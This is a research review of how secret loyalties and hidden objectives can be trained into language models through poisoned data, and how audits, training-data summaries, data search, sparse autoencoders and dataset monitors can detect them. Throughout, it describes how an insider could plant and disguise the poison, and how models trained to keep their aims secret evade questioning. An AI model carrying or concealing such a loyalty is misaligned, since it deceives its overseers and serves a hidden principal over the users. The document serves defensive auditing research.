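| Scraped websites | No, the insider didn't use the web |
| User data | Only if the insider passes them off as user chats and the developer had reported none |
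| Synthetic data | Only if a model wrote them and the developer hadn't already listed it |
| Other sources | No, a general description still fits |
| Copyright and illegal content | No |

A careful insider would copy the language, date and apparent source of the genuine conversations, so no entry would change. California's list is slightly more sensitive, because a developer who chose to give an exact number of data points would report 60,250 instead of 60,000. But a reader would have no reason to think 60,250 was wrong.

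The insider could also add the conversations in a later round of training, after the model's release. The Commission asks for an updated summary only when new data would change the summary's contents, and these conversations wouldn't change them. OpenAI states that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also apply to every later release in that model's lifecycle.

### What a more detailed summary could show

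The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges.

An exact total is useful when someone can compare it with another record. If the vendors' invoices cover 60,000 conversations and the summary gives 60,250, the developer has to explain the extra 250. The insider could prevent this mismatch by deleting 250 genuine conversations. A breakdown by topic would be harder to get around, since it might show an unexpected cluster of conversations about one election. Teams in an auditing game have grouped training data by topic, though they had the data itself rather than only a summary.

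A summary could also count how often the data mention each person. Neither law requires this, but it comes closer to what an auditor wants to know. Suppose each of the 250 poisoned conversations names the politician once. The count would rise by one eighth if the name normally appears 2,000 times, but about fiftyfold if it normally appears five times.

Whether an auditor would notice an increase depends on how much the counts usually vary. One new batch of conversations about current affairs could easily add several hundred mentions of a well-known politician, so an extra 250 on top of 2,000 would probably look normal, though the fiftyfold increase would be hard to miss. The extra 250 would stand out if mentions were independent of each other, because a count of 2,000 would then typically vary by only about 45 (its square root).

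Name counts therefore work best for obscure principals. The people and institutions that worry researchers most, such as heads of AI companies and national governments, are mentioned so often that extra mentions would be hard to notice. An insider working for one of them could also keep the count unchanged by rewriting 250 conversations that already name the principal, which would be impossible for someone with only five mentions.

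Rare names would also produce many false alarms. A vendor might write 250 practice dialogues about an invented shopkeeper, and the count for that name would jump as sharply as the count for the politician's. Somebody would have to read the conversations to tell the two apart, which requires access to the dataset. Publishing counts for rare names could also expose private individuals. A developer could protect them by leaving out any name with fewer than 300 mentions, but that would also leave out the politician, who has 255 mentions.

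The poisoned conversations could avoid naming the principal by praising the politician's policies or referring only to "the governor". In the experiments with obsolete bird names, models learned a 19th-century persona from examples that never described it. If models can learn a loyalty from equally indirect examples, counting names in the training data would not reveal it.

### Can a summary be held against its author?

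The developer writes the summary, but may also be responsible for the secret loyalty. A chief executive who ordered the loyalty could order a false summary too. If a lone insider is responsible, honest colleagues will compile the summary, but the insider may have altered the records they use.

Defenders of summaries can reply that a false statement is still useful, because it commits the company to a claim that investigators can later check against the data. The Commission requires summaries to be accurate and in good faith, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. Mätzler reports that the Office has also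 opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know that a summary is false long before an inspector does.

This reply is right about precise claims, but current summaries contain very few. A statement that vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks is true of both poisoned and clean datasets. In the imagined case, an investigator could find all 250 conversations and still find nothing false in the summary. If the developer had instead declared exactly 60,000 conversations, 41,000 from one named vendor and 19,000 from another, with no politician mentioned more than 100 times, the insider's additions would have made that declaration false.

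Someone would still have to check the declaration against the data. The AI Office won't check whether a developer trained on specific content, and the Commission's notice rules out a work-by-work assessment by the Office. An investigator who did check would also need to know that the developer had handed over the data it actually used. Cryptographic commitments made during training might help establish this.

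The threat of a fine gives an honest company a reason to search its own data before publishing precise figures. It is much less likely to deter an insider, who wouldn't have to pay the fine, or an executive who expects the loyal model to deliver control of a government.

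## Can auditors find the cause of a hidden aim by searching the training data?

An auditor with dataset access can read and search the training examples, but a few hundred revealing records may lie among millions of ordinary ones. The best-known test of whether people can find them is an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game run at Anthropic. All three teams that had the training data found the cause of the flaw, while a fourth team without the data did not.

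### A model that tried to please its grader

Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim of seeking high scores from the reward model, rather than loyalty to a person. A reward model is a program that imitates human raters and scores answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first invented 52 errors that such programs supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and scoring health advice lower if it recommends seeing a doctor. A different Claude model then wrote about 520,000 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered all 52 errors. Training on these documents taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real.

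The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors. They held back the other five as a test, and the trained model exploited those in 45% of the answers where it had the chance, compared with 17% for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it had learned a more general behaviour than exploiting the 47 errors it was trained on. The reinforcement learning also penalised the model for admitting what it was doing. Before that stage, it discussed the errors in about 40% of its answers to prompts designed to expose it, and afterwards in about 3%.

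A secret loyalty could have much the same structure, with a principal in place of the reward model. But this model put chocolate in sushi and quoted countries' populations for no apparent reason, so anyone who chatted with it for a while had something to investigate. A loyalty that activates only for certain users might show no symptoms during an audit.

### Four teams and their routes

The organisers gave three of the teams the model's weights and a large amount of training data. Most of it was a pretraining set of 4.5 million sequences, or stretches of text. Nearly all were ordinary Anthropic data, but about 450 (0.01%) contained documents about the Oxford study. The teams also received about 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers from fine-tuning and about 10,000 from reinforcement learning. These pairs showed the odd habits but almost never the reason for them, which was in the 450 sequences.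 The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

Each team had about a day to investigate freely. After that, the organisers would point out an odd habit of the model's, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the invented errors and list more than 90% of them. Marks and colleagues measured how long each team took to discover that the model knew about these errors, because the rest of the task was easy after that.

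Two of the teams used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate concepts called features.

| Team | Access | Route to the revealing documents | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature about reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | A list of odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
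| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Suspicious names and leaked phrases, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Never found them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

A single researcher produced Team 1's result. He gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", which echoed the game's instructions, and went through the features that became most active. After almost 200 features, he reached one about errors in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most were the planted documents.

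His 90-minute time is less impressive than it looks. The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. He was working in New York and solved the game before most of his teammates in California were awake, so the organisers put him and anyone who had seen his answer in Team 1 and the rest in Team 2. He had also trained some of the tools himself. Another researcher, who tested the game beforehand on a prototype model with the same kind of access, failed after nine hours.

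Team 2 catalogued strange behaviours and looked for features connected with them. Through one of these features, the team discovered that the organisers had mistakenly left scratchpad tags in 44 of the 70,000 fine-tuning examples. The model had used the scratchpad to plan how to please the reward model. The team used the tags in a prefill attack, writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue. This exposed more odd behaviours, and a prompt listing all the behaviours activated a feature about reward-model errors.

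Team 3 tried two approaches at once. In the first, it took the names of two fictional people, Carlos Mendoza and Jenna Wright, from a reinforcement learning example and searched the pretraining data for them. The search found a planted document about a different Carlos Mendoza. The team got this match by luck, because the Claude models that wrote the texts often use that name. In the second, the team used a prefill attack, starting the model's answers with words about what it should remember not to mention. Some of the hundreds of answers referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search for those terms, so Marks and colleagues think it would have won without the lucky match.

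Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it could not find the cause. In principle, the team could have found it by asking about the Oxford study by name, because the model would then describe the study and list all 52 errors. Without the data, however, the team had too many possible explanations. It couldn't rule out, for example, that someone had trained the model on each habit separately.

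### Searching by word, by meaning and by topic

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested simpler methods of searching the pretraining set. They already knew the answer, so their results show which queries work but not whether an auditor would think of them.

Keyword search finds every document that contains a given string. Search by meaning, or semantic search, uses a small language model to turn each document into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The auditor's query gets an embedding too, and the program ranks the documents by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the query's:

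similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the query and the document, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The table compares the two methods, with slightly different wording for each.

| Subject of the search | Keyword search: share of results that were planted | Search by meaning: rank of the first planted document |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 1 in 2 | 6 |
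| Concerning behaviour | 1 in 27 | 20 |
| Numbers with decimal places | 1 in 47 | 1 |
| Chemical elements with numbers | Less than 1 in 400 | 1 |
| Recommending films | Less than 1 in 400 | 32 |
| Poems about themselves | Less than 1 in 400 | Search failed |

Search by meaning was clearly better once an auditor could describe an odd behaviour, but it usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the same research for general readers, describes an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching with that recipe returns more recipes and nothing about reward models. An auditor looking for a loyalty could easily have the same trouble, because a search based on one slanted answer about sanctions would mostly return other texts about sanctions.

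Topic clustering works without a query. A program groups documents with similar embeddings, and a language model reads ten samples from each group and gives it a title. With 200 groups, none of the titles pointed to the planted documents. With 1,000 groups, one title described research on biases in reward models, and with 5,000 groups, two did. An auditor could therefore find the topic by reading 1,000 titles, whereas finding one planted document by reading at random would take about 10,000 documents. Marks and colleagues consider this tenfold gain too small to solve the game on its own, but suggest that a model could read the titles and flag suspicious ones.

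The planted documents were unusually easy to group because they all discussed the same study. Poisoned examples that favour one government on tariffs, shipping and fishing rights could be sorted into three groups, each with a harmless-sounding title.

### From the model's activity back to the data

A sparse autoencoder starts from the model instead of the text. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder learns to approximate that list as a sum:

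x ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is currently active, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate approximations that use few features at a time. The autoencoder in the follow-up study had a million features, nearly all of them inactive at any given token. The features have no preset meanings, so researchers work out what each one represents by reading the training texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor can find a suspicious document in the same way.

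Marks and colleagues first thought that Team 1 had uncovered knowledge the model was hiding. They then ran the same sentence through a semantic search, which doesn't use the audited model, and a planted document ranked 20th. The feature may have activated just because the sentence and the planted documents were both about misbehaving AI.

The chocolate omelette is better evidence for sparse autoencoders. While the model processed the recipe, a feature about reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million, among features about more ordinary things. The researchers also artificially strengthened and weakened features, and found that those about reward-model errors were among the features that most affected whether the model added chocolate. They chose the settings for this second test after seeing which ones worked, so it needs to be repeated elsewhere. If the result holds up, an auditor could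 start from one odd answer and find training documents that look nothing like it, which neither kind of text search did reliably.

This method may still depend on access to the dataset, because the original autoencoders were trained on data that included the planted documents. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether including those documents was necessary.

### Replays of the game

AI agents can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer, whereas people can play it only once. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to agents that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability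 tools and the ability to search by meaning were key to success. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

For *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on the same planted documents, then published the model and its data. After secrecy training, it hid its aim better than the original model and almost never confessed, even under prefill attacks like those that had given Team 3 its clues. One feature in a public sparse autoencoder, which hadn't been trained on the planted documents, became active both when the model exploited the errors and when it processed text about the Oxford study. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might not have seen its significance. The researchers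 didn't run a game or test data search on the new model. Their results suggest that questioning a model may stop working as secrecy training improves, which would make the data more useful to an auditor.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the original game with newer agents. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data did worse, because they assumed that the problem had arisen late in training and spent most of their time on that data, while the explanation was in the pretraining data. The same assumption would be more useful if an insider had poisoned the fine-tuning data.

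A sparse autoencoder trained only on general text didn't help these agents. Agents in Bricken's experiments likewise failed with an autoencoder that wasn't trained on the planted documents, but succeeded with one that was. Given those two results, Sheshadri's single feature is weak evidence that a general-purpose autoencoder is enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some successes without any training data by using a different tool, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences.

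The researchers also describe a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translated activity suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts into English for fine-tuning and left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This success outside a game is a good sign for data search, although a reply in the wrong language is much easier to notice than a slight political slant.

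### Why a real loyalty could be harder to find

The planted documents in the game explained the hidden aim in plain English. Marks and colleagues consider this a significant limitation because real training data may never state a model's aim, and they doubt that keyword search would work on real pretraining data. An insider would have little reason to write "this model serves the governor" when 250 conversations that subtly favour the governor might implant the same loyalty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing results across 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that models trained on written documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

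Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training far better when the poisoned documents stated it as a fact than when they demonstrated it. If loyalties work the same way, an attacker who avoids plain statements, which are the easiest poison to search for, would get a loyalty that is less likely to survive later training. Nobody has tested this on a loyalty.

The organisers also accidentally made the planted documents easier to spot. They had packed several into each sequence, so finding one immediately gave a team others, and the documents shared a recognisable style. Marks and colleagues believe the teams would have succeeded anyway. They are probably right about Team 3, whose other approach was already leading it to the same documents.

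Team 4's failure is limited evidence for the value of data because its five members came from outside Anthropic, while the other teams consisted of Anthropic staff. The fairest comparison is with Team 3, which had the model's weights but only sent it prompts. Those teams still differed in both their members and their access to data, and one game with four teams can't separate the two effects. The replays help because they used identical agents in every condition. Agents with only the pretraining data to search did well, while agents with neither data nor the new translation tool had no reliable way to win.

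None of the teams examined a clean model, and because they knew they were playing a game, they could reasonably assume there was something to find. We therefore can't infer from their success how often auditors would accuse an innocent developer or mistake a harmless oddity for a sign of a hidden aim. Two of the teams did spend time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, which was only a side effect of the planted documents.

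The teams also relied on the organisers to supply the data honestly. The organisers chose a sample that included the revealing documents, and they left out the reinforcement-learning episodes that had taught the model to keep its secret. Those episodes would probably have revealed the answer. A dishonest developer could make similar omissions to deceive auditors.

Even an honestly drawn sample of the training data can miss a small number of poisoned documents. The model in the game learned its aim from half a million documents, but Souly and colleagues implanted a crude backdoor with only 250. If a developer hands over a random 1% of a training set that contains 250 poisoned documents, the sample will include 2.5 of them on average, and none about 8% of the time. A random 0.1% sample will include none about 78% of the time.

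### Searching without a clue

An auditor with no idea what to look for could simply read records at random. If a fraction p of the records is poisoned and the auditor reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the game's pretraining set, p was 1 in 10,000, so reading 100 records would give about a 1% chance of finding a planted one. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires reading about 3 divided by p records. Here that is about 30,000 records, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

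| Dataset | Poison fraction | Records to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned conversations added to 60,000 genuine ones | 0.4% | About 720 |
| The auditing game's pretraining set | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, with 250 poisoned documents | 0.00016% | About 1.9 million |

The last figure holds only if clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, and all three hold only if the reader recognises a poisoned record on sight. One person could read 720 conversations in a couple of days, so random reading looks quite practical for the small fine-tuning set. But only about three of those conversations would be poisoned, and three that speak well of a politician might not seem strange.

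A dataset monitor, usually a language model that reads every record and flags suspicious ones, removes most of the labour of searching. In a dataset of a million records, 100 of them poisoned, a monitor that catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will produce 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so about 1 flag in 112 is correct. For half its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 clean record in 11,000.

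An auditor who only wants to know whether the dataset is poisoned has much less to read, because one confirmed example would settle that. Reading about 330 of the flagged records at random gives a 95% chance of seeing one. Without the monitor, the same chance would require reading 30,000 records. Removing all the poison is much harder. Somebody would have to read all 10,089 flagged records, and the ten poisoned records that the monitor missed would still be in the data.

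The number of flags alone wouldn't show that a dataset was poisoned. A clean dataset of the same size would produce about 10,000 flags, and that number typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the 89 extra flags from a poisoned dataset wouldn't stand out. A second monitor could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Keeping only the records that both flagged would leave 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. In practice, two language models would probably make mistakes on many of the same odd records, and an insider could test the poison against both in advance. Researchers have since tested a dataset monitor on data that implanted an actual loyalty.

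An auditor can also judge a dataset as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The agent could read the customer's data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. They tested it on five harmless datasets and on eight attacks whose individual records looked harmless to an ordinary content filter.

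With every tool available, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% with only the data and 1.4% when it could only question the models. The data were so useful because the agent could learn from them what to ask. In one attack, it learned a cipher from the training examples and used it to get harmful answers out of the model. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, though, because it is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of the harmless datasets.

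One of the eight attacks hid its harmful examples in 1% of the records, so an agent that looked at only a few records usually missed them. Egler and colleagues solved this by having other models summarise every part of the dataset and then summarise the summaries, which brought the examples to the agent's attention. If the harmful examples were in only 1 in 10,000 records, a summary could more easily leave them out.

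Pooling agents' reports helped here, as it had in the auditing game. With only the data and the ability to question the models, a single agent caught 20.3% of attacks at the 1% false-alarm rate, while an agent that reviewed the reports of ten others caught 50.7%. Giving the agent more tools also made it more suspicious of harmless datasets. It gave high risk scores to a set of ordinary examples in Kashmiri because fine-tuning on them had slightly weakened the model's refusals. The attack it caught least often used only sequences of numbers that looked harmless to a reader.

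## What happened when researchers trained a loyalty into models and tried to detect it?

The model in Anthropic's auditing game had a hidden aim of pleasing a reward model, so the game couldn't show whether auditors would find a loyalty to a person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to be loyal to one politician. They tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models, having an AI auditor converse with them, and having another model read the training data. Questioning exposed nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about. The model that read the data found poisoned examples without being given any hint.

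### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage extremists to act, even violently, if that would benefit the politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The loyalty needed no password because the content of the conversation triggered it. The researchers call the loyalty narrow because they chose in advance what kind of action the model would take.

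The training file held about 60,000 samples. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others were near misses in which the model behaved normally. The researchers also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model without the near misses to see what difference they made.

On new conversations that resembled the training data, the loyalty activated 70% to 77% of the time when the condition held. It almost never activated when the researchers changed the condition or swapped in another politician. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the conversations. Its scores matched a human reader's on 45 of 50 sample conversations. In the other five, it marked the loyalty as active when the human did not, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower.

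The model trained without near misses was much less precise. It activated in 77% of the conversations that met the condition, but also in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were directed against the politician and 19% of conversations about other politicians. Most of the errors about other politicians involved ones who resembled the intended politician. The model activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, and in none of 11 about a less similar figure.

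Banerjee doubted that such spillover would stop a competent attacker. The results from models trained with near misses support his view, because those models kept the behavior to its intended target and adding the near misses took little effort. The near misses show an assistant declining to help an extremist, which looks like good safety training, so a person checking the data would have little reason to object.

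### Questioning the models

Lamerton and Roger repeated their audits at five levels of auditor knowledge, because an auditor who suspects a particular politician has a much easier task than one who suspects nothing. They gave each level its own set of questions. The last column of the table combines the results for four models: the three of different sizes and the one trained without near misses.

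| Level | What the auditor knew | What remained to find | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Models can have hidden aims | Everything | 0 of 600 |
| Secret loyalty | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | The politician, the condition and the behaviour | 0 of 600 |
| Activation | The condition, but not the politician | The politician and the behaviour | 0 of 600 |
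| Principal | The politician, but not the condition | The condition and the behaviour | 29 of 600 |
| Ceiling | Both | Nothing, only confirmation | 62 of 600 |

At every level, they used five static techniques, meaning that the auditor works from prepared prompts and doesn't adapt to the answers:

- direct interrogation, which asks the model whom it serves, when and how;
- an assistant prefill, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer;
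- a scratchpad prefill, which makes those opening words look like private notes;
- base-model generation, which drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text about an assistant;
- model-completed human turns, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, level and technique. An answer counted only if it named the politician, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour. A judge model picked out the candidates and a human checked them, rejecting about a third. This is how often each technique worked once the auditor knew the politician:

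| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, no near misses | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interrogation | 10% | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Assistant prefill | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Scratchpad prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base-model generation | 3% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Model-completed human turns | 10% | 0% | 10% | 7% |

Direct interrogation, the least sophisticated technique, was the only one that worked on all four models. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises a paper that Lamerton co-wrote, says that direct interrogation of these models never succeeded. That was true in an earlier round of the experiments, which used ten answers per combination instead of thirty. In the later round, direct interrogation worked only for auditors who knew who the politician was.

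Oddly, knowing the politician helped but knowing the condition didn't. This is possibly because the politician's name appears throughout the loyal examples, so it may bring back what the model learned from them better than a general description of extremist users does. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this explanation.

Even a success rate of a few per cent can be useful, because an auditor can easily ask many questions. The 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty in 5 of 150 answers when the auditor knew who the politician was. At that rate, 100 answers would give about a 97% chance of at least one true confession. The auditor would still have to recognise it, because models often invent secret loyalties under this kind of pressure. Lamerton and Roger could tell the true confessions from the invented ones only because they had written the loyalty themselves.

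At the ceiling level, the auditor has already supplied everything the model is supposed to reveal. The trained models were still doing more than repeating the question, because the three untrained models never gave a qualifying answer in 150 attempts each, even at that level. The highest rate was 33% (10 answers out of 30), for direct interrogation of the largest model at the ceiling level. This may mean that larger models have more information about their own loyalties, but the sample is small.

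Prefills and similar tricks have also failed to reveal other kinds of hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried five prefills and five prompts that took the model out of its role as an assistant, collecting 100 answers from each model for each attack. The five models showed signs of hidden behaviour no more often than matched controls did.

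### An automated auditor

Because a fixed list of questions leaves no way to follow up on a suspicious answer, Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program that conducts whole conversations. An auditor model plays the user in scenarios it makes up as it goes along, and a separate judge model then scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to test every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, now develops it.

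Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. They compared four of the judge's scores: how concerning the transcript was, how much it needed human attention, how far the model cooperated with misuse, and whether it facilitated terrorism. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the trained and untrained versions scored about the same until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. The scores for the smallest models were too erratic to compare.

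At the ceiling level, people also read the transcripts. They found loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest trained model, 10 of 20 with the 7-billion-parameter model, 8 of 20 with the largest and 14 of 20 with the one trained without near misses. But they found it in 14 of 20 conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model too, which had no implanted loyalty.

The untrained model looked loyal because the loyal behaviour was helping with something a well-behaved assistant would refuse, and small models with weak safety training often help with such things anyway. Petri's auditor was playing supporters of this particular politician, so any harmful help it got would benefit the politician. Someone who read one of those transcripts without a comparison could easily have concluded that the untrained model had a secret loyalty. The near misses made the problem worse,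 probably by teaching the trained models to refuse more extremists than the untrained ones did.

An auditor therefore needs a matched control. One option is the same model without the suspect training, which a developer usually has but an outsider may not. Another is to repeat the conversations with a different politician. When Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, the loyalty's actual target stood out on three of Petri's four scores. When they repeated the static questions, the model gave qualifying answers 18% of the time for the actual target and 4% to 8% for the others. With only 50 answers for each politician, the margins of error overlap.

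This procedure works best for confirming a suspected loyalty, because it starts from a particular politician and condition. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that running it for every plausible pair would take too much computing power.

The tests also showed that the loyalties could be unreliable. The researchers trained three more models on diluted data, in which loyal examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. These models activated in 55% to 65% of the conversations that resembled their training data and met the condition. In Petri's conversations, they activated in only 0, 3 and 0 of 20, even at the ceiling level. The users Petri improvised presumably sounded different from those in the training examples. Real users would too, so such a loyalty would rarely activate outside the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could make it more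 reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but also easier to trigger for an auditor who guessed the condition.

The models may also have detected that they were being tested. The researchers wrote that the activation condition included signs that the situation was real and that nobody was probing the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the conversations more realistic. An add-on for the third version tests models with the instructions and surrounding software they have in real use. More realistic conversations might activate a loyalty that otherwise stays inactive during tests, but the auditor model would still have to mention the right politician.

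### Having a model read the data

The dataset monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. For each of the three diluted mixtures, it read 100 randomly chosen conversations and rated each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalties. The clean conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

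Lamerton and Roger report how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the assumption that each draw of 100 contained the same share of poisoned conversations as the mixture it came from.

| Poison fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Estimated poisoned conversations in the draw | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
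| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 | 7 or 8 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | About 6 | About 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | About 3 | About 2 |

Across the three draws, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 of roughly 22 poisoned conversations (about 40%) and 6 of roughly 278 clean ones (about 2%). It wrongly flagged two clean conversations in each draw. The share of flags that were correct fell from 71% to 33% because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. There is no evidence in these figures that the monitor got worse at recognising them.

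These rates are worse than the 90% and 1% in the earlier example of a monitor. With 250 poisoned conversations hidden among 60,000 genuine ones, they would produce about 100 correct flags and 1,300 false ones, so about one flag in 14 would be correct. These figures are rough because one more or one fewer poisoned conversation among the top-rated ones would change the percentages noticeably. The sample drawn from the weakest mixture also had about a 4% chance of containing no poisoned conversations.

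Lamerton and Roger argue that even a single correct flag is enough, because a person who read it would start an investigation. This is convincing for their data, because the correctly flagged conversations showed an assistant giving practical help with political violence, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. The two false flags in the weakest mixture were sexually explicit chats, which a reader could quickly dismiss. A company's own fine-tuning data would probably contain fewer such chats than an unfiltered collection, so it might also produce fewer false flags.

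The result is much weaker evidence about whether a monitor could detect a subtle loyalty. A monitor that looks for concerning content is well suited to finding incitement to violence, which is concerning no matter who benefits. An answer that leans slightly towards one government on sanctions would probably score 1 or 2, like thousands of harmless answers about politics. A better monitor would have to compare how the assistant treats different people across many conversations, but Haiku saw only one conversation at a time.

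The experiment also did not test an attacker who first ran the poisoned examples through the monitor and removed those it flagged. By the estimates above, more than half of the examples would have passed, even though the researchers had apparently made no effort to disguise them. The remaining examples might or might not still implant the loyalty.

### How many examples the loyalty needed

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to give the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed, harmless sentence made the model declare its love for the politician. The model learned this abruptly, between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 it responded to the sentence every time. The loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000 samples, nearly 70 times as many, to reach an activation rate of 70% to 77%.

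Kwon had predicted that a loyalty would take more data than a backdoor, and this result is the first direct evidence for that prediction. The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, since the model, the politician and the training method were the same in both cases. But the result doesn't show that a loyalty needs 60,000 examples. The file included near misses as well as loyal examples, and fewer examples might have been enough if they had been more varied or better written.

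The ordinary backdoor also misfired at first. After about 1,000 samples, the model declared its love in response to 21% of the inputs that didn't contain the trigger sentence. This fell to 1% only after 16,000 samples. An attacker who stopped as soon as the backdoor worked would have produced a model that soon misfired in ordinary use. If loyalties behave the same way, an attacker might need more poisoned samples to keep a loyalty secret than to instill it, which would give a dataset monitor more to find.

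Diluting the poisoned data made little difference to how often the loyalty activated. It activated in 61.5% of suitable conversations when 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, in 64.5% at 6.25% and in 55.5% at 3.125%. Each activation rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so there is no clear trend. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the share of poisoned data matters much less than the amount. The diluted models wrongly activated in at most 3 of 200 conversations where the condition didn't hold, and in none of 100 about other politicians.

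Even at the lowest fraction, 3.125%, the model was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The employee imagined earlier, who slips 500 pairs into a fine-tuning set, would reach that number only if the developer went through the whole set almost a hundred times. The fraction is also more than seven times that of 250 conversations among 60,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few hundred examples can create a loyalty. It also doesn't rule this out for larger models, which often learn from fewer examples, because the dilution tests used only the 7-billion-parameter model.

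An auditor who judged tampering by how far a model's everyday answers had drifted from the original model's would have been misled here. On ordinary chats, the diluted models had drifted about six times as far as the main ones, even though a much smaller share of their training data was poisoned. The likely cause is the added WildChat data, which changed how the models answered in general.

### Quieter loyalties

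Sheshadri and colleagues had already built models with a less conspicuous loyalty. Their collection of 56 models covers 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. This preference resembles the slanted advice that worries many researchers more closely than encouraging violence does. Four models have each behaviour, and they differ in how they learned it and how the researchers trained them not to confess.

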